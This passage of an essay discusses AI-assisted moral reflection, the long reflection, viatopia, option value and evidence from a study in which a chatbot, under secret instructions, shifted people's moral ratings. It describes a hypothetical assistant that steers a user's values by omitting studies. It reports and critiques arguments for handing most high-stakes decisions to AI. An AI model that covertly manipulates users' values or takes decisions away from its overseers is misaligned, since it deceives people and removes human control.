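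The other system relies on experience. The simulated Karin works on a salmon farm for a year, lives with a family that depends on it for another year, and keeps whatever attitudes survive. She grows fond of the village, but she watches thousands of salmon and never comes to care about them. She decides that her principle was really about animals that form attachments, which she thinks include hens but not salmon, so she narrows the principle and keeps buying salmon.

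Each of these is a reasonable way to think. Consistency has exposed many prejudices, and experience has changed many minds for the better, as it did for the woman who taught evening classes in a prison. Each simulated Karin approves of the procedure that produced her. One thinks affection for the farmers distorted the other's judgment, and the other thinks her rival followed a formula she never really believed. The real Karin can choose between them, but she would then be deciding what to value, which the AI was supposed to do for her.

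The same procedure could also give a different answer if the AI presented the considerations in a different order. If the AI simulated Karin using language models like those Tennant and colleagues tested, it might mistake the models' sensitivity to order for hers.

Carlsmith accepts that many procedures may give the same answer to some questions. Hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to torture cats or devote their lives to eating bricks. Similarly, both simulated Karins might agree that farms should stun salmon before slaughter, since this costs little. An AI's prediction deserves more weight when reasonable procedures give the same answer. When their answers differ, Carlsmith would treat idealized selves as advisers whom a person can follow or ignore.

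### Conservative and open-minded reflection

People who reflect with an AI's help also have to decide how many of their current beliefs to open to revision. Lukas Gloor, a writer on the foundations of ethics, distinguishes conservative from open-minded strategies. A conservative reflector protects some convictions and works out the details, while an open-minded one tries to learn as much as possible before favouring any view.

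If Karin took a conservative approach, she might tell the AI that pain matters in any creature and ask it only to find out which creatures feel pain. This would stop her from narrowing the principle, whether narrowing it would be a mistake or an improvement. A slave owner in 1750 could have used the same strategy to protect the belief that some people may own others. An open-minded strategy would leave that belief open to challenge, but it would also expose good convictions to addictive experiences, unfairly persuasive arguments, and subtle pressure from the AI adviser. The reflection might also never end, because a person can remain uncertain however much they learn.

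One argument for keeping an open mind about one's values is that doing so carries no risk. If all good reflection leads to the same conclusions, people with fixed convictions may fail to reach them. If it leads to different conclusions, none is better than another, so people lose nothing by keeping an open mind. Gloor replies that people with firm convictions do have something to lose. A woman who has devoted her life to ending factory farming could give up a cause she still thinks worth fighting for, only because of some arbitrary detail of the reflection procedure.

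Gloor thinks neither strategy is best for everyone, and even an open-minded person has to make judgments about how to reflect. Someone who trusts their judgment enough to design virtual-reality experiments on their own values may reasonably trust it on some moral questions, where they have had more practice. If there are moral truths, the right strategy is easier to describe, because people should become more conservative as they come to see the right answers. But feeling certain is poor evidence that they have found those answers, as the example of the cult member shows.

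### Whether reflection would converge

The choice of procedure would matter much less if every procedure led to the same values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue against expecting most people with power to come to hold an accurate moral view and want to act on it, even under reasonably good conditions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with very different outlooks agree that health and wealth are good because both are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants can both support curing malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might create a state of unbroken bliss in which people hardly want anything, but the second might see little value in it. People also conform to avoid the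 consequences of not doing so. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Above all, people have hardly begun to reflect, and their values could move further apart as they continue, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions get further apart the longer they walk. This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to find, people could start far apart and end up close, so the comparison shows how values could diverge but isn't evidence that they will.

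Past moral progress may be weak evidence that something is drawing people toward the same values, because people with modern values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that enslaved people, women and others helped to end their own mistreatment by protesting and organising. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, but chickens and salmon can't protest or organise, so even a reliable source of past progress might not help them.

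Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, which cause much of today's disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, but they think people with different starting points and ways of reflecting might still reach different values without making any mistake. That seems right if there are no moral truths to find, and the two simulated Karins show how even one person could end up with different values.

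In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says that people who don't believe in moral truths can usually replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. If Carlsmith is right, there may be many such processes, so this replacement is less simple than it looks. MacAskill would aim for viatopia, an intermediate state that keeps many moral views and possible futures open. Others think AI should take a more active part in choosing the final goal.

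### The case for handoff

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks that only a small share of possible futures are very good and that people are unlikely to aim for them. The essay therefore argues that the AI systems should think hard about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments, because copying present values could preserve the mistakes in them.

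The argument from virtue is that evolution made humans only moderately kind and honest, whereas developers can try to make an AI as kind and honest as they like. Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's models are already nicer and more reflective than people. But a model trained to be pleasant may be pleasant for many reasons, including sycophancy, so its niceness in conversation is weak evidence of how it would use power.

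The other two arguments concern competence. A world with superintelligence would pose very hard problems, such as sharing out the resources of space or stopping small groups from using new technology to destroy civilisation, and a much cleverer mind should handle them better. Some of these problems may also arise too quickly for people to respond. Speed is a good reason to let an AI stop an attack that would be over in seconds, as some cars already brake automatically, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether fish matter morally, since nobody has to settle that question so quickly.

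Many people would prefer humans to decide with AI advice. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But everyone can tell that Carlsen is better because chess players agree on what counts as winning. If an AI recommends closing every salmon farm and a parliament refuses, there is no agreed test of which of them is right.

A better argument against relying on advice is that people might ignore it even if they believed it. Many people conclude that eating meat is wrong and go on eating it. If AI advisers convincingly explained that wild animals or conscious computer programs were suffering on a huge scale, voters might still do nothing, and the suffering would continue because the decision was left to them.

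### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think today's systems are ready and sets six conditions. There must be strong evidence that the AI is not secretly pursuing other aims, from its behaviour when it could get away with misbehaving or from studies of its inner workings. It must be good at philosophy and sometimes hold moral views that people don't. It must remain willing to revise its values, but they must be coherent, so that they change only for good reasons. It must be intelligent enough for the decisions people give it, and vastly more intelligent than people before it takes over most of them. It must have made good decisions when less was at stake, perhaps by running a company, and people must have spent some time making high-stakes decisions with its advice.

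The AI's skill at philosophy would be the hardest thing to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better than the best humans. They could judge its clarity and spot bad arguments, but they disagree with each other on the questions that matter most, and a persuasive AI might impress them as much as one with good judgment. Irving's idea of testing moral debate against expert opinion has a similar weakness.

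The conditions are also in tension, because people would test the values the AI has at the time, and an AI that keeps revising its values might hold quite different ones twenty years later. People could test it again if they were able to take their power back, and Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to be reversible. Otherwise, they would be trusting the way the AI changes its mind, and a few years of running a company would reveal little about that.

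### Disenfranchisement and alien conclusions

A handoff would take most important decisions away from most humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all the conscious beings of the future may be digital, and that humans who kept control might deny them any say. Humans could hand off decisions by giving such beings political rights and letting them outvote everyone else. Since there could be billions of them for every human, the benefit to them would outweigh the loss to humans.

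This reply depends on many guesses, including that digital minds will be conscious and that AI will care about them more than people do. It also weakens the argument from virtue, because the systems making the decisions would belong to the group that benefits. An AI might sincerely conclude that the universe should contain many more AIs, but people would have reason to consult someone outside that group.

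Bentham's Bulldog also argues that democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. People already leave decisions to elected representatives and don't let children vote. But voters can remove their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up.

The essay also proposes a compromise: humans would keep the solar system, and AI would decide how to use everything beyond it. This might satisfy both sides, because common-sense morality is mostly concerned with what happens near home. But salmon farms are on Earth, so the compromise would leave Karin's question with humans. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it would allow serious moral errors nearby.

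People might also find the AI's conclusions alien. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the future will seem alien whoever is in charge, because values will change greatly over a long time unless someone locks them in. But this treats all change alike. People who change their minds for reasons they accept may end up with values that would astonish their ancestors, even though nobody imposed those values on them. This kind of change is an alternative to both lock-in and drift, and handing moral questions to AI might remove people's motive to attempt it.

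Another reply is that people have reason to do what they would want to do after more reflection. Someone about to drink from a glass has a reason to stop if they would stop on learning that it contains poison. This is true, but as with Fred's diamond, the reason comes from something the drinker already wants, which is to live. The example doesn't show that Joe has a reason to build patterns of light because a galaxy-sized Joe would want them.

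If there are no moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AI follow a compromise among the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. Perhaps half would want as much total happiness as possible, 30% would see no reason to create extra people, and 20% would count a new life as good only above a certain level of happiness. Carlsmith's objection applies here, because another reasonable procedure for idealizing people's views might swap the first and last groups' shares. The AI might then create far fewer people, each much happier. By the last group's standards, the first group's ideal world could be worse than an empty one, so the designers' choice of procedure might matter more than any election ever held.

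### Learning and becoming

In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) argues that AI can speed up only part of moral reflection. In 2018 MacAskill imagined humanity debating its values for perhaps 10,000 years, and some people now think AI could shorten this to weeks or months. Torges thinks they treat two activities, learning and becoming, as one. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs, and AI can make it enormously faster. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. People have to do this themselves, through experience and practice that take a lifetime.

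Suppose an AI simulates a man's future a billion times and reports that, if he became a more whole person, he would give up his desire for revenge. He still wants revenge. He has a prediction of how he would change, but he hasn't gone through the change himself. If the simulated futures differ, the report also doesn't show which one he should trust. He could hand his decisions to an AI, but he would first have to choose whether it should follow his present values, his predicted values or the moral truth. Torges concludes that an AI can help as a mentor, coach or friend does, but can't give him the answer.

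Torges also argues that it doesn't help to predict what someone will choose. If the prediction stays true after the person hears it, either they would have chosen that anyway or the prediction caused the choice. This seems to overlook that a prediction can help someone find an experience that will inform their choice. If an AI told Karin that people like her usually start to care about fish after a week on a salmon farm, she would still have to spend the week there, but she could go next month instead of in ten years.

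The line between learning something and becoming someone else is also not always sharp. Karin already cares about pain, so learning that salmon feel it might make her stop buying them the same day. Much moral disagreement may likewise depend on facts. Bentham's Bulldog could add that some people already want to do whatever is right, even if it is very different from what they expect. They could let an AI act for them without first becoming someone else, though they would still have to decide which AI to trust.

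### If there are moral truths

Torges argues that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, does not settle the case for handing moral questions to AI. If realism is true, AI could learn ethics quickly, as it does other subjects, but people can know what is right and not care. They may need to understand a truth deeply, or become more virtuous, before it moves them, and they can refuse to do either.

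Bentham's Bulldog answers that moral truths describe what people should care about, and that few people believe in such truths without caring about them. But elsewhere the essay argues that people have little desire to do what is right whatever it turns out to be, and uses this as a reason to take decisions away from them. Both claims could be true if the first is about people who think a lot about moral philosophy and the second is about everyone else. In that case, Torges's worry applies to most people.

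Realism also makes the test of philosophical ability more important, because people would need some way to tell an AI's discovery of a moral truth from a persuasive mistake. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check ethical claims. Once people were confident in the AI's philosophical ability, Bentham's Bulldog would ask it whether it had found an objective truth. If that confidence were misplaced, people would have little reason to trust the answer.

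Even so, realism strengthens the case for acting before everyone has changed. If it is wrong to keep salmon in crowded pens, it is wrong whether or not Karin has come to mind. Torges's argument is more convincing about how people should live their own lives than about cases where others suffer while they make up their minds. Parliaments abolished slavery before every slave owner had a change of heart, but their members had heard the arguments and could defend the law to those who disagreed. An AI could supply such arguments about fish and leave the vote to people.

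### Drift in the inputs and choices in the design

Idealization could correct much value drift. If Karin's old assistant had steered her, an AI that carefully extrapolated her values would consider the studies the assistant left out and the fact that it had shown her upsetting footage when she felt low. The AI could then predict whether she would keep her new belief if she knew all this. Few other safeguards could undo the effects of months of selective evidence so thoroughly. Idealization would work less well for the cult member, who might want the AI to give the cult's teachings special weight. On Yudkowsky's account, the AI is supposed to take into account people's wishes about how their values are extrapolated.

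But the correction replaces one hidden influence with another. Someone at a company would have to decide how much weight to give consistency, which experiences to simulate and when to stop. Small changes in these settings could reverse millions of people's predicted views on fish, without anyone meaning to manipulate them. The settings might be easier to inspect than an assistant's choices over months of conversation, but only if the company published them and people understood what they did.

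Whether idealization allows endorsed change depends on what the AI does with its prediction. If the AI acts on it at once, it changes Karin's shopping without changing her values. If it explains the prediction and she agrees, she has changed her mind in a way she accepts, and the AI may have saved her years. A short distance in Yudkowsky's sense is therefore a good sign of endorsed change, as long as the explanation isn't manipulative. Christiano has suggested using a person's idealized judgment to detect manipulation, but that would require a trustworthy idealization first.

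Yudkowsky thought that a human who wants to help a friend, Fred, should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky exempted superintelligence from this rule, partly because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere. Today's AI systems haven't shown that they predict people's considered values much better than humans do, so the rule should apply to them too. Karin's assistant could tell her that she would probably give up salmon if she thought about it longer, explain why, and order the salmon if she still wanted it.

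## Reversible decisions and keeping options open

Some people conclude that society doesn't have to restrict moral reflection, or find the right formula for idealizing anyone's values, as long as people put off irreversible decisions while they are still thinking. For example, Karin can stop buying salmon if she regrets it, but she can't get her savings back after putting them into an irrevocable trust for fish welfare. On this view, she could discuss fish with any AI she liked as long as she put off the trust, because a mistake would affect only a few dinners.

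A decision can be reversible for one party and final for another. Karin can stop buying salmon, but that won't bring back the salmon she has already eaten. Keeping options open lets people choose differently later, but it doesn't prevent all losses in the meantime.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious version of this idea comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. *What is existential security* quotes the three phases that Ord set out for humanity in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. People would first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe is low and stays low. They would then work out what kind of future would be best, a phase called the long reflection, and only then try to bring it about.

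Ord puts security first because he thinks the present risk is high. According to a review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have only a 16% chance of avoiding one during a thousand years of debate.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill described a long period of moral reflection for humanity. He suggested it could last 10,000 years in one interview and perhaps a million in another, and compared it to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts another billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as seven hours of an eighty-year life. During this period, people would keep as many options open as possible, including which method of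 moral reasoning to use. AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps design new experiences, but people would make the judgments, at least at first. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

It was long unclear whether the reflection should come before or after superintelligence. In the discussion of Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord said he had meant it to come before, and thought MacAskill had too. Under this plan, people would use narrower, safer tools, such as theorem provers, and delay superintelligence until they could make the risk low or were sure they couldn't avoid it. The order greatly affects the risk of manipulation, because if someone builds a superintelligence first, the whole debate depends on that system's honesty from the start.

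### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one example of viatopia, a state in which a society is likely to go on to a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, lost hikers can climb to higher ground to help them work out where they should go.

MacAskill contrasts aiming for a viatopia with designing an ideal society and aiming for that, which past generations did confidently and badly. He also contrasts it with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, a very low risk of catastrophe, people who are willing and able to reflect on their values, and a wide variety of possible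 futures.

The last item on the list is enough stability that no one can easily overturn these arrangements, so a society has to close some options to keep others open. Letting voters abolish free debate gives them an extra option now, but they may have far fewer later if they use it. Most people would accept a rule against abolishing debate. It is harder to say whether voters should also be barred from handing their decisions to an AI, and whoever decides that has already answered an important moral question.

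### What economists mean by option value

Economists have a precise account of why keeping options open is valuable. OECD's *Quasi-option value* traces it to work published in 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, separately, by Claude Henry. Suppose a landowner can either preserve a forest or clear it irreversibly for farming. The owner knows what the farmland would earn but not what the forest is worth, since its plants might contain something valuable.

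In the OECD's example, preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits to find out can still get 320 in the good case. In the bad case the owner can clear the forest after all, which brings the total to 140 instead of 60. The gain from waiting, which economists call quasi-option value, is

QOV = E(wait) − max[E(clear now), E(preserve for good)]

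where E is the expected value, meaning the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show in *Quasi-Option Value* that people who ignore the chance to learn will be too quick to do things they can't undo. But an irreversible step may still be right if its benefits are large enough. The OECD also notes that there is no reason to wait if people would learn nothing by waiting.

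Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish between learning that doesn't require action and learning that does. A biologist can study a forest's plants while the trees are still standing, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. When people can learn only by acting, the case for some action is stronger. Moral questions involve both kinds of learning. Scientists can study whether fish feel pain without closing any farms, but a country that wants to know how its coastal villages would live without salmon farming may have to close a few. Keeping options open therefore allows small trials and sometimes requires them.

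### Waiting when reflection can go wrong

The landowner in the forest example learns more by waiting but still wants the same thing. When people reflect on their values, however, waiting can change what they want. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

A parliament has to decide whether to sign a permanent treaty on fish farming. The right decision is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing. If it decides now, it has a 60% chance of being right, so deciding now is worth 60. Waiting costs 5 and raises the chance of being right to 85%, provided that the reflection goes well. But with probability q, someone or something corrupts the reflection, and the chance of being right falls to 30%. Waiting is then worth

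(1 − q) × 85 + q × 30 − 5 = 80 − 55q

This is more than 60 only if q is below about 36%. Waiting is worth 74.5 when q is 10%, but only 52.5 when q is 50%, in which case the parliament would do better to decide in a hurry. Being able to wait therefore doesn't replace protection from manipulation. A safeguard that cut q from 50% to 20% would add 16.5 points, over three times the value lost to the delay.

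The result depends on how harmful the corruption is. If it only wasted everyone's time and left the chance of being right at 60%, waiting would be better as long as q was below 80%. Delay is a much better bet when the likely failure is a useless debate than when it is persuasion in the wrong direction.

The risk also grows with the length of the wait. If the reflection has a 2% chance each month of becoming permanently corrupted, q passes 36% in the twenty-third month. To stay below 36% for 10,000 years, the yearly chance would have to be less than about one in 22,000. Ord is more optimistic because he expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That would make long reflections much safer, but it assumes that people would notice changes in their own values.

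One commenter on Dai's essay illustrates the problem by imagining someone who spends a century trying to find the prime factors of an enormous number. They make honest progress and accept useful hints, but then a hypnotist convinces them that the answer is 2 × 2. Their century of careful work does not protect them from manipulation at the end.

### Bootstrapping and lock-in escape velocity

No government is likely to agree to 10,000 years of debate. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with something much shorter. When AI begins to improve very quickly, the leading country could pause its most advanced development for a month, perhaps without losing its lead. Its leaders could then decide to take another month, and then several more, making each decision with more information and better AI advice than they have now.

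Constitutions could work the same way. The leading country might invite every other country to a one-month convention on questions such as who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems should have. If the delegates didn't feel ready, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then renegotiate. The process might take months or thousands of years. MacAskill also hopes that leaders who reflect a little will realise they should reflect a lot more.

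The same mechanism can work in reverse, in what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose a world government can make itself secure for ten years. It uses those years to develop the means to stay in power for another twenty, then uses the twenty to secure another forty. At each stage, it only needs to be able to extend its rule before the current term runs out. A group could also secure its position first and fix particular laws or values in place later. The point of no return may therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

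Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's proposal, observed that constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer could be a gradual slide into lock-in. Watts also doubted that people would keep extending a pause for reflection. They may change their minds about pausing as they reflect, whereas a government that wants power keeps the same motive and gains more means with each success. Another commenter worried that people who favour rapid AI development would oppose even a one-month pause once they heard that it might grow.

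The best way to tell whether a temporary arrangement is reversible may be to ask whether its opponents can still end it. A vote on renewing a temporary constitution is a real choice if a coalition of countries could leave after a year and still govern and defend themselves, but it is a formality if the convention has meanwhile given one country control of the only advanced AI.

### People who no longer want to go back

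People who can still reverse a decision may not want to. Suppose Karin's steering assistant has persuaded her to set up the trust, and her bank makes her wait a year before she signs. If the assistant keeps steering her during that year, she will be more convinced at the end than at the start, and the delay will have done her no good even though it worked as the bank intended.

In an article that MichaelA quotes, Lukas Gloor questions the argument that humanity should focus on surviving and leave moral questions to its descendants because they will understand them better. Gloor replies that this option value helps most if careful, modest and compassionate people control the future, but such people would avoid most of the terrible outcomes anyway. The main danger is that events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. Gloor accepts that option value still counts for something,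 because even wise descendants would have more to learn.

Delay helps against influences that wear off. European law gives people fourteen days to cancel most things they buy online, and many shoppers lose their enthusiasm in that time. The slick video that convinced Karin that fish feel nothing might no longer have persuaded her by the weekend. But a waiting period works only if the pressure stops before the period ends, and a personal assistant can keep influencing its user every evening.

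### Review dates, records and outside groups

People who can't rely on wanting to reconsider their moral views can schedule a review in advance. Karin, for example, could decide to go over her views about the ethics of food with her sister every January. Because the date is fixed, she would do this even if she hadn't noticed anything wrong. But the review could be worse than useless if her sister has been using the same assistant as Karin.

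Written records would help with this. Before the conversations about salmon began, Karin could have written down what she believed and what would change her mind. A year later, she could compare that with what did change it, and see that she had said she would want to read the studies on both sides. The record has to be written before the steering begins, because a summary written afterwards would include only the studies the assistant had shown her.

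A sunset clause, the equivalent of a review date for laws, makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends such clauses for major new laws and institutions, especially on questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights to give AI systems. Thomas Jefferson had earlier told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill adds that if AI makes events move much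 faster, a law could expire after a certain amount of computing instead of a number of years.

A serious weakness of sunset clauses is that they make good changes as temporary as bad ones. Britain passed its law abolishing slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Under Jefferson's rule it would have expired in 1852, and the sugar planters would have needed only to block its renewal. The default when legislators can't agree therefore matters at least as much as the expiry date. For a new and uncertain rule about AI rights, expiry may be a sensible default. For a law that protects people or animals from serious harm, it would be safer to require a review and keep the law in force unless legislators repeal it. But legislators would first have to agree on what counts as serious harm, which could be difficult because a law's opponents can say that it harms them, as the planters did in 1833.

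A government heading toward lock-in will also renew its own powers, so the review should be conducted by someone other than the people who benefit. One possibility is to keep several groups that think about the same questions with different AI systems, or with none. If everyone who uses one company's assistant has come to think that fish don't matter, and people who don't use it haven't changed their views, someone should find out why. The difference wouldn't show which group was right, since the assistant might have better arguments.

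Any of these precautions can become too restrictive. If Karin has to justify every new belief to her sister, she will probably stop changing her mind. If the group that avoids AI can veto whatever the others decide, nobody can act until the people who have heard the fewest arguments agree. A better arrangement might resemble Britain's House of Lords, which can usually delay a bill from the elected chamber for about a year but can't block it permanently, so it can demand a second look without deciding the result.

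Economists have studied how much freedom people should leave their future selves. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models savers who expect to learn more about their needs but also to be tempted to overspend. The best plan for them always includes a minimum level of saving. By analogy, a society might rule out a few extreme and irreversible choices and leave people free to do everything else. The analogy is imperfect because the savers know they will be tempted to spend too much, while nobody knows in which direction AI will change people's values. That makes it harder to say which choices a society should rule out.

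Another commenter on Dai's essay tentatively proposed a limit based on the values of 2026, reasoning that if nearly everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, it would be a sign that some destructive ideology had taken over. The commenter acknowledged that earlier civilisations with such a rule would have preserved the duty of wives to obey their husbands. The idea is more useful as an alarm than as a limit, since a large departure from present values could trigger a review that starts without assuming the new values are wrong.

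### Whether protecting reflection requires knowing the answer

Some critics think that anyone who could protect a long reflection would already know enough to skip it. Suppose a world authority uses AI to keep the debate free of manipulation. A citizen complains that people who hate posting on social media have too little influence, and asks the authority to correct for this. Ignoring such complaints may let the people who post most decide the future. But if the authority accepts every reasonable one, it will end up managing the whole debate, which will then only lead people to a conclusion that its AI could have calculated.

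*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests that there may be a "basin" of good reflective governance, meaning a range of starting points from which people and institutions tend to correct their own mistakes. If so, people don't have to know where reflection should end or what the perfect process is, as long as they start somewhere inside the basin. The essay recommends AI tools that help many people understand complex information, negotiate and trust one another's promises. It also recommends reducing humans' role in decisions slowly, if at all, and suggests that an agreement among 100,000 people would be safer than one among a hundred.

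This seems a good answer for crude threats. People protected newspapers from censors without first agreeing on a theory of truth, and they could similarly forbid jailing the losing side in a debate about fish. It is less convincing for subtle threats, such as an assistant that leaves out half the studies, because protecting against those requires knowing what a fair presentation looks like. Careful reflection may also lead to more than one basin of values, and the rules people start with may then determine which one they end up in.

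Ord would avoid giving the reflection much formal structure. Philosophy had none for the past three thousand years, and designing one might trap people in a bad process. But AI can now argue privately with millions of people at once, so the lack of structure may have been safer in the past than it would be now.

### Whether time mends human flaws

Dai disagrees with the suggestion in the name "long reflection" that people mainly need more time to think, and lists eight flaws that time alone may not fix. For example, people have no moral theory that works, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. They compete for status, often through morality, and rarely admit it. They are also easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments. Since these flaws affect how people think, more thinking could make the results worse.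 Dai would therefore like people to see the task as a "Long Self-Correction" that might fail.

Ord replied that he largely agreed, and that he saw the correction as part of the reflection. They still differ about what comes first. Ord would deal with the current dangers, build good defences against new ones, and then reflect. Dai believes that humanity can't be secure until it has mostly finished correcting itself, because flawed people might go wrong early on or stop too soon out of overconfidence. In the parliament example, Dai thinks q is high at the beginning, when the safeguards are also newest.

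Dai's main source of hope is that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time, and that this may continue if nobody gains the power to end it. One commenter finds the progress less mysterious, arguing that technology made decent behaviour cheaper and bad behaviour more visible. A rich person in 2026 has no use for slaves because machines and paid services do the work, but most people still pay for cruelty to animals that they say they oppose. If that is right, cheap salmon grown without fish might achieve more than a century of discussion would. But technology can't be the whole explanation, since many historians think that slavery was still profitable when Britain abolished it.

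### Stagnation and tyranny

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects to what it would take to enforce a long reflection. Most irreversible changes come from many small choices, rather than one dramatic decision, and these add up over a few decades until nobody could practically undo them. Preventing that for centuries would require far more control over everyday life than preventing nuclear war would, and Hanson thinks the result could fairly be called a world government. People would grow up in a static society and come to regard it as right. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, small groups could block it, and it might never end.

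Ord calls this a straw man because he and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy, and never proposed banning all new technology until philosophers had finished. Life would not have to stand still, but someone would have to stop every company and government from building superintelligence, possibly for thousands of years. Whoever had that power could use it for other things. A reflection that depends on such an enforcer is exposed to lock-in escape velocity from the start.

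*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people may think worse when growth slows, partly because they would lose the check on bad ideas that Christiano thought competition provides. And if the economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, so people use moral arguments to fight for a larger share. MacAskill has suggested that free migration could provide a check, since people move to societies they find better. But he has also suggested limits to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the others, so the most attractive countries might have to turn people away.

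The safety of a well-protected pause could itself change people's values in a way nobody chose. A commenter on the same essay points out that a sense of emergency moved many dedicated altruists, so fewer people might develop such commitment in a world that had already dealt with its worst problems. The commenter doesn't say whether this would be good or bad.

Expanding into space while still reflecting, as some critics prefer, also has risks. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people settling other planets a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and that people doing so today might take factory farming. Bentham's Bulldog hopes AI could compress a thousand years of reflection into a few years, though, as Torges argued, AI may not speed up the part that requires people to change.

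The two sides are closer on modest measures. Hanson allows that society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and MacAskill has proposed rules of roughly that kind. For instance, countries could agree to restrict claims on resources in space, starting only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments can see a rocket launch, so they could enforce such a rule without watching everyone. Applying the same approach to chatbots would be much harder. If assistants gradually persuade a few hundred million people that fish don't matter, there is no single step to delay, and by the time the change is obvious most voters may be happy with it.

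## How far conversations with AI change moral views

A chatbot could gradually persuade millions of people that fish don't matter, but only if conversations with AI change moral views. The case for restriction is stronger if these conversations change views easily and permanently. If most changes are small or soon fade, people can leave AI-assisted reflection unrestricted and correct mistakes as they notice them. But weak effects would also be a problem for people who want AI as a partner in reflection, because a chatbot that hardly changes anyone's views can't do much to improve them.

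Researchers have measured several kinds of change, which don't always occur together. After talking with an AI about salmon, Karin might rate crowded pens as 7 out of 9 for wrongness instead of 5, support a law requiring farms to stun their fish, or stop buying salmon. She might also conclude that pain matters in any creature, which would change her mind about much more than fish. That last kind of change is the hardest to measure and the closest to what people fear when they say AI could corrupt human values.

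### Ratings of single acts

The most direct evidence on moral judgments comes from an experiment by Yue Teng and colleagues, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does poor work and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class.

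After rating each act, the participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to raise any rating below 5 and lower any rating above 5. For the other four, a chatbot discussed neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the acts again.

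The chatbot argued with 26 of these people for a stricter view of some acts and a more lenient view of others. When it argued for a stricter view, their average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and it was 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for a more lenient view, their average fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and it was 6.97 two weeks later. Their average rating of the control acts stayed at 5.40 and was 5.37 two weeks later. Across all 47 people, the lenient arguments lowered ratings from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81, while the control ratings went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the changes after the first session were small enough to be due to chance.

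Probably no one held these views strongly. The researchers chose moderately immoral acts, and people in a pilot study had rated their confidence in their judgments at only 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9 on average. Many people would presumably defend their views on abortion or eating meat more strongly than their view of a teammate who passes only to his friends.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that discussed cats and dogs. The researchers infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. But the researchers don't report asking participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, and people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

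A more serious problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. People who give a high or low rating in a few seconds tend to give a more moderate one next time, whatever happens in between. To check for this, Teng and colleagues separately examined control acts that people had first rated above 5 and below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the first session, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate effect.

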